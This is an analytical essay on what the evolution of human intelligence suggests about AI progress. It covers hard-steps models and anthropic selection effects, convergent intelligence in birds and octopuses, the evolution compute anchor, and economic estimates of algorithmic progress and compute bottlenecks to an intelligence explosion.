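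The wheel is some evidence that the last steps to human intelligence could be relatively easy for evolution and relatively hard for researchers. Engineers found wheels easy to make, but evolution almost never produced them. A self-replicating machine the size of a butterfly, another of his examples, is ordinary for evolution, but no engineer has been able to build one so far. The difficulty of a design can therefore differ greatly between evolution and engineering. His prediction is safer for a project that copies the brain closely than for one that reaches similar abilities by other means, and he says much the same.

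Engineers also have to do some things in order. Yudkowsky notes that nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. He also points out that the chip maker Intel has not doubled its research staff to get new chips twice as fast, which suggests that many of its discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. But a good idea doesn't need hundreds of generations to spread, because other engineers can copy it.

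### Was the gap in the path or in the space of possible minds?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether a simple change, one that moderate selection for culture could produce in, say, 100,000 years, would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. If so, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is largely a result of the path evolution took, and a different path might have closed it gradually. If not, culture does little for an animal until its other abilities are nearly human, and any path to human intelligence would include a sudden jump.

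Ngo thought chimpanzees already had good general and social skills and mainly lacked cultural ones, such as language, imitation and teaching. He gave rough odds for three explanations.

He gave a 40 per cent chance that culture becomes useful only once other abilities are in place. If animals copy a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, it lasts for about 10 copies on average before it is lost. At 95 per cent it lasts for about 20, so a small gain in accuracy doubles how long knowledge lasts. This could produce a sudden jump, but some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number that survive might still rise smoothly.

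He thought there was a 45 per cent chance that evolution had missed an opportunity. Language is useless to a speaker without a listener, and an animal that shares what it knows may get nothing in return, so selection on individuals can fail to favour abilities that would benefit everyone. But chimpanzees already help one another in other ways, and teaching could have begun among close relatives.

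The remaining 15 per cent went to the possibility that cultural skills are complicated and need earlier skills as a foundation. In that case, even developers who had always aimed for cultural skills might see them improve suddenly once the foundation was there.

One critic objected that evolution had not missed anything. The critic gave the example of a physicist who picks up abstract algebra quickly after years of using related mathematics. The physicist had spent those years learning physics, not doing a bad job of learning algebra. Likewise, the critic said, evolution was not selecting for culture, a point Christiano had already made. Ngo regarded this as another description of the same facts.

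He also doubted that developers' selection for useful abilities would be enough to make AI progress smooth. He gave only a 30 per cent chance that researchers continually pursue every simple and powerful change, and cited the years when most of the field dismissed neural networks after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. If researchers overlook a simple idea for long enough, it could have a large effect when someone finally tries it.

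The citrate experiments are a small version of Ngo's test, and there the ability was missing mostly because of the path evolution had taken. When Van Hofwegen and colleagues selected directly for it, even the original strain soon took the first step. Chimpanzees would be a much harder case, because they have small populations and long generations. 100,000 years is only 4,000 generations of 25 years each, so selection would have to rely mostly on variation that chimpanzees already have. If culture needed even one specific new mutation with a 3 per cent advantage, a population of 10,000 would take about two million years on average to acquire it, although a geneticist who knew which letter of DNA to change might find the edit simple.

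## Can one success tell us how hard the steps were?

We can infer very little about how hard human evolution was from its success alone. Only beings whose ancestors became intelligent can ask the question, so they will always find a success in their own past, however unlikely it was. Calculations of how long mutations take assume ordinary luck, and hominins may have had much more. The timing of the steps and the abilities of other animals are better evidence. They suggest that evolution could produce complex learning and tool use repeatedly once animals had nervous systems. They also suggest that hominins needed at most about one extraordinary stroke of luck, though nobody knows whether they needed any.

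### The selection effect

The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec both argued that engineers should be able to build human-level AI, since blind evolution produced human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, pointed out that this assumes evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, every civilisation that looks into its past will find that evolution produced its ancestors.

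This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions needed for observers to exist also limit what they can observe. It can hide the difficulty of every step that our existence required, including the origin of life and the first nervous systems, but not the difficulty of evolving echolocation, which bats have but our ancestors did not need. Suppose we thought it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets with observers. Finding it on Earth would make the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one.

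### Two rules for reasoning about your own existence

Philosophers disagree about what we can learn from the fact that we exist. Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules using a story about a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms and find that its number is 10 or lower.

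- Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if someone had picked you at random from all the observers who actually exist. Everyone has a low room number after heads, but only 1 per cent of people do after tails. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of about 99 per cent.
- The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers in your position. Before you see the number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. The low number then favours heads by the same factor, so you end up at even odds.

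Suppose that a million planets have life, and that intelligence evolves either on all of them, because it is easy, or on just one, because it is hard. Under the self-sampling assumption, our evolution is no evidence either way, because every civilisation makes the same observation in both cases. Under the self-indication assumption, our evolution makes the easy case a million times as likely as the hard one.

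The self-indication assumption therefore strongly supports Chalmers and Moravec, though it doesn't imply that evolution was very quick. If intelligence usually evolved early in a planet's life, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as ours. The rule also has consequences that many people reject, such as that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, object that the rule would favour any bizarre theory that includes enough observers. Neither rule is generally accepted. The answer depends more on biology under the self-sampling assumption, so the details of evolutionary history matter most to people who accept it.

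### Why hard steps look evenly spaced

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans took about half the Sun's lifetime to appear. The pace of evolution and the lifetime of a star have no obvious connection, so he thought it would be a strange coincidence if intelligence typically took about that long to evolve. If it typically took much less time, we should have appeared when the Earth was much younger. He concluded that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that we are one of the rare exceptions.

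Carter explained the delay by proposing one or two hard steps, each of which would take longer on average than the time available. Robin Hanson illustrated the consequences with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. A burglar who succeeds might spend 0.005 and 0.09 hours on the two easy locks, then 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours on the others. The three hard locks take about the same time, although the hardest is 100 times harder than the easiest of them, because we count only burglars who finish within the hour.

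The general result follows in four steps:

1. Suppose that intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order. Once a step is possible, it has a small, constant chance λ of happening in each unit of time.
2. The chance that all n steps fit into a habitable period of length T is about λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × Tⁿ/n!.
3. The difficulty of the steps affects how rare success is, but not when the steps happen in the histories that succeed. In those histories, the dates of the steps are like n points scattered at random along a line of length T.
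4. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps with an average length of T/(n + 1). The gap after the final step is the time left before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) note in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that cancer researchers have used the same model since 1953. A cell typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous, and the risk rises with age roughly as the model predicts.

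We can also use the formula in reverse, to estimate the number of hard steps from a known gap. Hanson and colleagues use a habitable period of 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. In some climate models the Earth stays habitable for longer, about another 1.86 billion years, and *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) finds that two processes left out of earlier estimates would probably not shorten this by much.

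| Gap | Length (billion years) | Implied number of hard steps |
|---|---|---|
| From a habitable Earth to the first life | 0.4 | 12.5 |
| From now to the end of habitability | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| The same, with the longer estimate | 1.86 | 2.3 |

Single gaps vary a lot, so these estimates are rough. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle value.

### What the short final interval implies

With six hard steps in 5.4 billion years, the average gap is about 770 million years, whereas hominins have existed for about six million years. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has happened since the split from chimpanzees. A quick calculation supports this. If the last of the six steps has only just happened, the other five should be scattered at random over the previous 4.3 billion years. The chance that any of them falls in the last six million years is about 5 × 6 ÷ 4,300, or 0.7 per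 cent.

Ege Erdil, in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, considers a stronger conclusion, that the change from apes to humans was too quick to be a hard step. But the wait for a step begins when the step becomes possible, not when a lineage splits from its closest living relatives. If monkeys or crows could also have taken the step, it might have been possible for tens of millions of years before hominins happened to take it. The conclusion is much better supported if only an animal very like the apes of six million years ago could have taken the step, because a hard step would then usually have taken hundreds of millions of years longer.

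Even in that case, extinction could make a hard step look quick. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extended Carter's model to include disasters that undo earlier steps. Suppose a lineage of apes has a 50 per cent chance of dying out every million years. Lineages that take a very unlikely step before dying out will take it after about 1.4 million years on average, whether the step would normally need a billion years or a trillion. Apes have small populations and breed slowly, so extinction was a real danger for hominins.

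The short final interval is therefore good evidence against a long series of hard steps in hominin evolution, at least if setbacks were rare. It is compatible with any number of easy steps, and with one hard step of any difficulty. The evidence against many hard steps partly supports the argument that the last steps in AI will be quick, but a single missing discovery could still take researchers a long time.

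### Were there any hard steps?

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024, published in Science Advances in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues question whether hard steps are needed to explain our late arrival. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. These are 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the longest gaps are only two or three times the shortest. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern fits Carter's model but argue that changes in the Earth's environment could also have produced it.

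Their main example is oxygen. The atmosphere had almost none until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. People can't live long-term with less than roughly 53 to 59 per cent of today's level, and the air has reliably contained that much for only about the last 400 million years. Carter had assumed that humans could have appeared at any time in the Earth's history. If they could have appeared only in the last 9 per cent of it, their late arrival is much less surprising.

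Proponents of hard steps also point out that each candidate apparently happened only once. Mills and colleagues give three other ways this could come about:

- Other lineages took the same step but died out. Plants and algae get their chloroplasts from a bacterium that an ancestor absorbed more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had absorbed another such bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species, so its extinction could easily have erased the evidence.
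- The first lineage to take the step filled the available niche and kept others out.
- The first lineage changed the environment so much that nobody could take the step again. The oxygen from photosynthesis, for example, destroyed the conditions in which life began.

Humans might be an example of the first two. Modern humans may have helped drive the similarly large-brained Neanderthals to extinction.

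Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the effect of oxygen before Mills and colleagues published their reassessment. They started by giving equal weight to a wide range of possible difficulties, then updated on the dates of the steps. Quick steps became more likely when they assumed that late steps had to wait for oxygen or land animals, but more than 60 per cent of the probability still went to rates that would produce intelligent life on fewer than one in a trillion such planets. This result depends heavily on their starting assumptions, which allowed average waits of up to 10¹⁹ years. All waits much longer than the Earth's lifetime fit the dates about equally well, so the dates can't show how hard a step was.

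Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, but if oxygen delayed the later steps, as they suggest, Carter's coincidence is no longer a strong reason to believe in hard steps. Their explanation works less well for the final step, because there had been enough oxygen for humans for some 400 million years before humans appeared.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that two steps, the genetic code and symbolic language, were hard for a more specific reason. A code and its interpreter are each useless without the other, so both must appear together and keep working despite errors. In cells, the problem is worse because the genes encode the machinery that reads them. Prokopenko and colleagues use game theory to argue that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads through such a bottleneck, but they present this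 as a conjecture and don't estimate the odds. Language would fit the hard-steps model as the one hard step in hominin evolution. If so, AI developers can avoid much of the difficulty by training their systems on a language that already exists.

### Birds and octopuses

The selection effect has much less influence on evidence from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar abilities. Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved in our ancestors, but not that it evolved in crows. A second independent success rules out the most extreme odds against an ability evolving. Multicellular life, for example, seems to have evolved more than 40 times, so its evolution can't be astronomically unlikely.

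The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was probably a tiny worm with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large brains, good memories, visual communication and tool use. Birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago. Crows make tools from sticks and leaves, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) finds that ravens do about as well as great apes in both areas.

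These birds have small brains but many neurons. *Bird brains* reports counts by Olkowicz and colleagues showing that parrots and songbirds (a group that includes crows) have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size, even though primate brains are also densely packed with neurons. Birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the forebrain. According to *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes*, some crows and parrots have as many neurons as some primates in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that contains the cortex in mammals.

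Most of a mammal's cortex has six layers, while a bird's pallium has dense clusters of neurons. Researchers disagreed for decades about whether the two had a common origin, as Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) recounts. Harvey Karten saw similar circuits in both and thought that birds and mammals had inherited them from a shared ancestor. Luis Puelles found that the circuits grow from different areas of the embryo's pallium and concluded that they had evolved separately.

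Studies published in Science in February 2025 mostly support Puelles. Researchers led by Fernando García-Moreno and Henrik Kaessmann tracked which genes were active in individual cells and where those cells were in the developing brain. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, found that birds and mammals share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons. But according to García-Moreno's institute, Achucarro, most excitatory neurons, which activate other neurons and carry signals between regions, evolved in new ways in each group. A third study, which used deep learning, suggests that birds and mammals inherited at least some of the same genetic tools, according to Quanta Magazine.

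So evolution found at least one forebrain design besides the six-layered cortex that supports flexible problem-solving. But the two designs are not wholly independent, because both lineages started with a pallium and many of the same cell types. That shared inheritance could have taken extraordinary luck to evolve, and the selection effect would hide this from us. Shulman and Bostrom make the same point about eyes, which evolved many times but always use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.

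### Comparing birds and monkeys with equal numbers of neurons

If one brain design is much better than another, animals with that design should be cleverer for the same number of neurons. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) tested this with two parrots and two monkeys:

| | Parrot | Monkey |
|---|---|---|
| More neurons | Blue-and-yellow macaw, 3.1 billion | Squirrel monkey, 3.2 billion |
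| Fewer neurons | Grey parrot, 1.6 billion | Owl monkey, 1.5 billion |

The researchers collected reports of how each animal and its close relatives behave in the wild, and removed details that would identify the animal as a bird or a monkey. Then 83 people, most of them recruited online, rated how intelligent the behaviour seemed. They also rated how much each kind of behaviour, such as tool use or social life, mattered for intelligence.

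Participants judged the macaw and the squirrel monkey more intelligent overall than the other two animals, and did not consistently favour birds or monkeys. This suggests the number of neurons matters more than whether they form layers or clusters.

The result is weak evidence. It depends mainly on tool use, which researchers had recorded in the wild for both of the animals with more neurons and neither of the others. The comparison covers only four species, and biologists have studied some animals much more thoroughly than others. AI Impacts also had no test scores for these species to check the ratings against. It pointed to studies in which strangers' ratings of people's intelligence correlated at 0.38 with those people's test scores, but rating a parrot from a written description is a different task.

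The comparison also matched parrots and monkeys by the number of neurons in the whole brain. Parrots have most of their neurons in the forebrain, whereas monkeys have most of theirs in the cerebellum. If forebrain neurons matter most, the parrots had a large advantage, and equal ratings would mean that the monkeys' brain design achieves more with each forebrain neuron.

### Where convergence stops

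Convergence covers the middle of the path to human intelligence, but neither end:

| Step | Where it evolved |
|---|---|
| Nervous systems | Apparently once, according to Shulman and Bostrom |
| Complex learning and tool use | Octopuses, birds and several groups of mammals, including primates and elephants |
| A forebrain with billions of neurons | Birds and mammals |
| Symbolic language | Hominins only |
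| Cumulative technology | Hominins only |

The lack of a second technological species doesn't prove that the last steps were hard. The first species to develop technology on a planet will always start out without equals, and it may then stop others from catching up. Humans have caused many extinctions and now dominate the niche that another toolmaker would need.

But the animals that show complex learning is fairly easy to evolve also show that further progress is not automatic. Suppose, for illustration, that ten lineages each spent 20 million years at roughly the level of a crow or a monkey, and only one went on to develop technology. That would be one success in 200 million years of opportunities. Even this rate might be too high, because the selection effect guaranteed that we would see one success. The other lineages may have failed because they lacked hands or had too little to gain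 from larger brains, rather than because they lacked a better algorithm.

The brains of octopuses or crows might also be hard to build on. Shulman and Bostrom compare them to chess programs, which beat the best humans at chess but can't easily be adapted to anything else. If these brains have a similar limit, their evolution is poor evidence about how hard it is to reach human-level intelligence.

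### The evolution anchor

AI forecasters have also used evolution to estimate how much computation human-level AI might need. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, compared AI training with several biological quantities, which she called anchors. The evolution anchor is the total computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. She estimated that animal brains together perform about 10²⁵ operations per second, and multiplied this by 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years) to get 10⁴¹ operations. She gave this anchor a weight of only 10 per cent in her final forecast, according to *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022).

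Its main use is as an upper bound, since developers could in principle simulate evolution and select for intelligence if all else failed. Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar calculation in 2012. They estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution within a year would require a computer capable of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, and thought that a century of further hardware improvement would not be enough. They also expected that engineers could greatly reduce the computation by selecting directly for intelligence, but couldn't say whether the reduction would be a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

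The selection effect weakens the upper bound because evolution may have succeeded on Earth only by luck. If it succeeds on one planet in a million, developers might need to repeat the whole process a million times, which would take 10⁴⁷ operations. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* uses 10⁴⁷ as the top of its range for this criticism. Erdil points out that the multiplier has no obvious limit, since the true odds could be far lower. One reply was that a million separate attempts are much less useful than a single search a million times as long, so the bound should rise by less than a factor of a million. Erdil answered that this doesn't help if there is no limit to how lucky evolution may have been.

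The anchor also leaves out the environment. Sempere notes that developers would have to simulate the animals' world as well as their brains. Estimates that include the whole Earth range from 10⁴⁵ operations to 10⁶⁰, the higher figure being for a simulation of every molecule.

A better reply to Erdil is that developers need to repeat only the steps they haven't already taken, so luck in the origin of life or the first neurons doesn't matter to them. Luck in hominin evolution might matter, but hominins account for very little of the total computation. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before farming at under ten million. If each brain performed 10¹⁵ operations per second, a common rough estimate, six million years of such a population would come to about 2 × 10³⁶ operations. Developers who already had an ape-level system could repeat that about 50,000 times before reaching 10⁴¹.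 The original bound could therefore still hold if hominin evolution had a one-in-50,000 chance of success, but not if the chance was one in a billion.

Today's training runs use far less computation than the anchor of 10⁴¹ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The anchor is 200 trillion times larger than that, and would still be two trillion times larger than a run that used 100 times as much computation as Grok 4. AI systems already do expert work in many fields, so the anchor greatly overestimates the computation those abilities require. It remains relevant only as a possible ceiling for abilities that AI still lacks.

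## Does progress in AI algorithms depend on resources in the same way?

Progress in AI algorithms also depends on resources, above all on compute. But the supply of compute grows much faster than hominins' energy supply did, and researchers search less blindly than evolution. Many of the largest measured gains came from designs that far outperform older ones only when trained with a lot of compute. More research effort might make up for a shortage of compute, but the best attempt to measure this produced opposite results.

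### How the resources match

| In evolution | In AI development | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Compute | Many copies of a model share one training run |
| Population | Researchers and experiments | Researchers choose what to try |
| Generation time | Length of an experiment | Small experiments can stand in for large ones |
| Fitness (number of surviving offspring) | Usefulness | Developers can pursue a design before it is useful |

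Every hominin had to grow and train its own brain, and then feed it every day. A developer can train a model once and copy it many times, although running each copy uses more compute. Hominin brains took about three million years to triple in size, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity more than triples every year. Better models earn revenue that pays for more chips. Hominins had a similar feedback loop, in which better tools brought in more food, but it worked over hundreds of thousands of years.

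A larger population of animals produces more mutations, but few of them are helpful. Researchers choose experiments they expect to work, so a small team can find designs that random variation might never produce. But doubling the number of researchers may not double their progress, because people duplicate one another's work and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. A developer can also use compute to run AI agents as extra researchers. These agents don't need the many years of childhood that a hominin did, because each new copy starts with everything the original learned.

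A hominin generation lasted about twenty years, while each full run of the scaling experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) took about 12 hours. Researchers can also run many small experiments at once and extrapolate the results to a large model. This extrapolation fails when a method behaves differently at large scale, as some of the most important methods do.

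Unlike natural selection, a research group can work for years on a design that doesn't yet beat its rivals. Developers also select for usefulness throughout development, as Christiano argued. But they often judge usefulness by a stand-in, such as a benchmark score, which can mislead them.

The largest difference is that engineers plan their work and copy one another's results. A useful gene variant takes hundreds of generations to spread, whereas a laboratory can adopt a rival's published design in its next training run and combine it with improvements from elsewhere. But *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a leading company may keep an innovation secret, and that some innovations work only with one company's combination of models and hardware.

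### Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is usually measured by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. If a new method reaches the same score with a third of the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 3. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied this measure to hundreds of language models and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Over just under a decade, that is a reduction by a factor of about 22,000.

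Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) explains why such figures are uncertain. Developers often don't publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks rarely last long enough to compare old models with new ones. Some researchers choose a level of performance and plot how the compute needed to reach it falls over time, often using only a handful of models. Others fit a statistical model, which may wrongly assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Including their margins of error, the published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Anson Ho, who wrote the article and was first author of the 2024 estimate, now guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

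Not all of this is progress in algorithms. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the 2024 model DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but Ho doesn't think their designs differ enough to explain that gap. Better training data probably accounts for part of it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in data since 2019 with improvements in model design and training methods since GPT-2. They found larger gains from data, but call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less.

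Some of the measured progress is therefore in learned content, and resembles the growth of human culture more than the evolution of a better brain.

### Designs that need scale

A scale-dependent innovation is an improved algorithm whose advantage grows with the amount of compute used. Ho and colleagues judged that such innovations contributed little, but Gundlach and colleagues later concluded that they were the main source of progress.

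Gundlach and colleagues trained small networks, with at most 29 million parameters, and removed modern improvements one at a time to see how much more compute each network then needed. Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain. All of them together, including the change to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. If their separate gains had multiplied, the total would have been 21.7-fold, so improvements can overlap.

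The researchers then compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads text one piece at a time and carries forward a running memory. They fitted a curve to each. In these formulas, C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and the result is the model's prediction error above an unavoidable minimum:

- LSTM: 39.7 × C⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁷
- Transformer: 86.2 × C⁻⁰·⁰⁹³

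The transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. We can use the formulas to calculate its advantage at any scale:

1. Train an LSTM with 10¹⁸ operations. Its excess error is 39.7 × (10¹⁸)⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁷ ≈ 2.47.
2. Find the compute at which a transformer has the same error. Solving 86.2 × C⁻⁰·⁰⁹³ = 2.47 gives about 3.9 × 10¹⁶ operations.
3. Divide one by the other. The transformer needs about 26 times less compute.

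| Operations used to train the LSTM | Operations a transformer needs to match it | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7-fold |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26-fold |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94-fold |
| 10²² | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 340-fold |

Each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. According to the formulas, the LSTM performs better below about 10¹³ operations, so a researcher who could run only tiny experiments might have rejected the transformer. The later rows are rough estimates because they extend well beyond the experiments and the published values are rounded.

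Gundlach and colleagues made their own extrapolation to the compute of leading models in 2023. They estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, which is roughly the product of three factors:

- 352 from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
- 3.7 from Chinchilla scaling, which divides compute better between model size and data
- 2.6 from everything else they counted

The efficiency gains from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling depend on scale. The two together account for more than 10 of the nearly 12 doublings in efficiency, or 88 per cent. With small amounts of compute, the total gain from all known improvements is less than 100-fold.

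The total is very sensitive to the slopes of the curves. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25 per cent, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, though the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it. They did not test changes in data, and they left out innovations after 2023, including advances in reinforcement learning.

If they are right, some apparent progress in algorithms is really growth in compute. Compared with an LSTM, each larger transformer looks more efficient than the last, even if nobody has improved the design. Using an earlier version of the same figures, the research organisation Forethought estimated in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) that efficiency doubled about every 7 months while compute was growing, but would have doubled only every 13 months with compute held at 10¹⁸ operations. Even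 at the slower pace, almost all of the improvement came from the transformer.

A better algorithm may therefore help little until compute increases, much as Yudkowsky suggested that better algorithms would have helped little in small brains. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by either T or the quality of the algorithms (A), whichever is smaller. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect until T grows.

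But this dependence may be weaker than past progress suggests. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers might have developed algorithms suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute had been fixed, they would have had more reason to look for other improvements. Forethought adds that each new level of compute may reveal algorithms that nobody could have noticed in smaller experiments. If compute stopped growing at a very high level, researchers might still have many of these algorithms left to find.

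### Can research effort replace compute?

Suppose a company's research staff grew a hundredfold, perhaps because AI systems joined it, while its compute stayed the same. How much its research sped up would depend on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Economists can estimate it from how companies respond to prices. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2 per cent more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2.

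Labour and compute are substitutes if the elasticity of substitution is above 1. If it is below 1, they are complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the other. At zero, they work only in a fixed ratio, like bicycle frames and wheels. The table uses a standard formula that gives labour and compute equal weight. Its illustrative values show how much research effort would grow if compute stayed the same.

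| Elasticity | Effort with 100 times the researchers | Effort with 10,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | no change |
| 0.5 | × 2 | × 2 |
| 1 | × 10 | × 100 |
| 2 | × 30 | × 2,550 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. The answer depended on what they assumed researchers need:

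- **Total research compute:** the elasticity is 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, as they would if the two were substitutes.
- **Experiments close to the size of the largest models:** the elasticity is −0.10. The largest models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

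Much therefore depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. If important designs show their full value only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, an elasticity near zero is more plausible.

The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make the estimate of −0.10 badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. When they calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89, which would make labour and compute weak complements.

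Newer work hasn't resolved the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with others, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It suggests asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) doesn't model compute shortages, only when AI can replace human researchers. It treats different research tasks as complements, so the tasks that only people can do may hold back the rest.

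### Do ideas get harder to find?

Even with enough compute, each improvement may take more work than the last. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required increasing research effort. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this pattern to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster.

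Progress can accelerate even as new ideas get harder to find, because better AI can also supply more research effort. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, they will finish it in three-quarters of the time, and progress will accelerate. If it takes three times as much work, they will need 1.5 times as long, and progress will slow down.

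*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes both effects in a formula for research in general. Progress slows as technology advances and speeds up with research effort. The formula defines research effort as C⁰·⁷ × P⁰·³, where C is cognitive labour and P is the other inputs. The 0.7 comes from labour's share of spending on research and development. A 10,000-fold increase in cognitive labour would multiply effort by about 630, even if the other inputs stayed the same. Ideas would have to become much harder to find to cancel out that gain.

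But the formula assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. With the same weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the 10,000-fold increase in labour would multiply effort by only 3.3. So the strength of the reply to Thorstad depends on whether AI labour can be effective without much extra compute.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without more staff or compute. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7:

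1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that efficiency rises in proportion to effort.
2. A gain in efficiency of about 15 per cent raises a model's score by about one point.
3. To keep the acceleration going, each extra point must therefore make research about 15 per cent more productive.
4. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold increase in productivity over a period in which its models gained 16 points. That is about 9 per cent per point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4.

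On this estimate AI hadn't reached the threshold, and the reported fourfold gain is probably too high. But the threshold is uncertain too. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and the other values stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent and the reported gain exceeds it. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising as models improve.

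Training data could also be a limit. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage would slow an acceleration but not stop it.

### What the events of 2026 add

AI agents already do some algorithmic research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of research decisions in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. Agents generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging.

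OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. It could have used that compute for experiments, so it evidently valued the extra coding labour more. But the initial share may have been tiny, in which case the company gave up few experiments.

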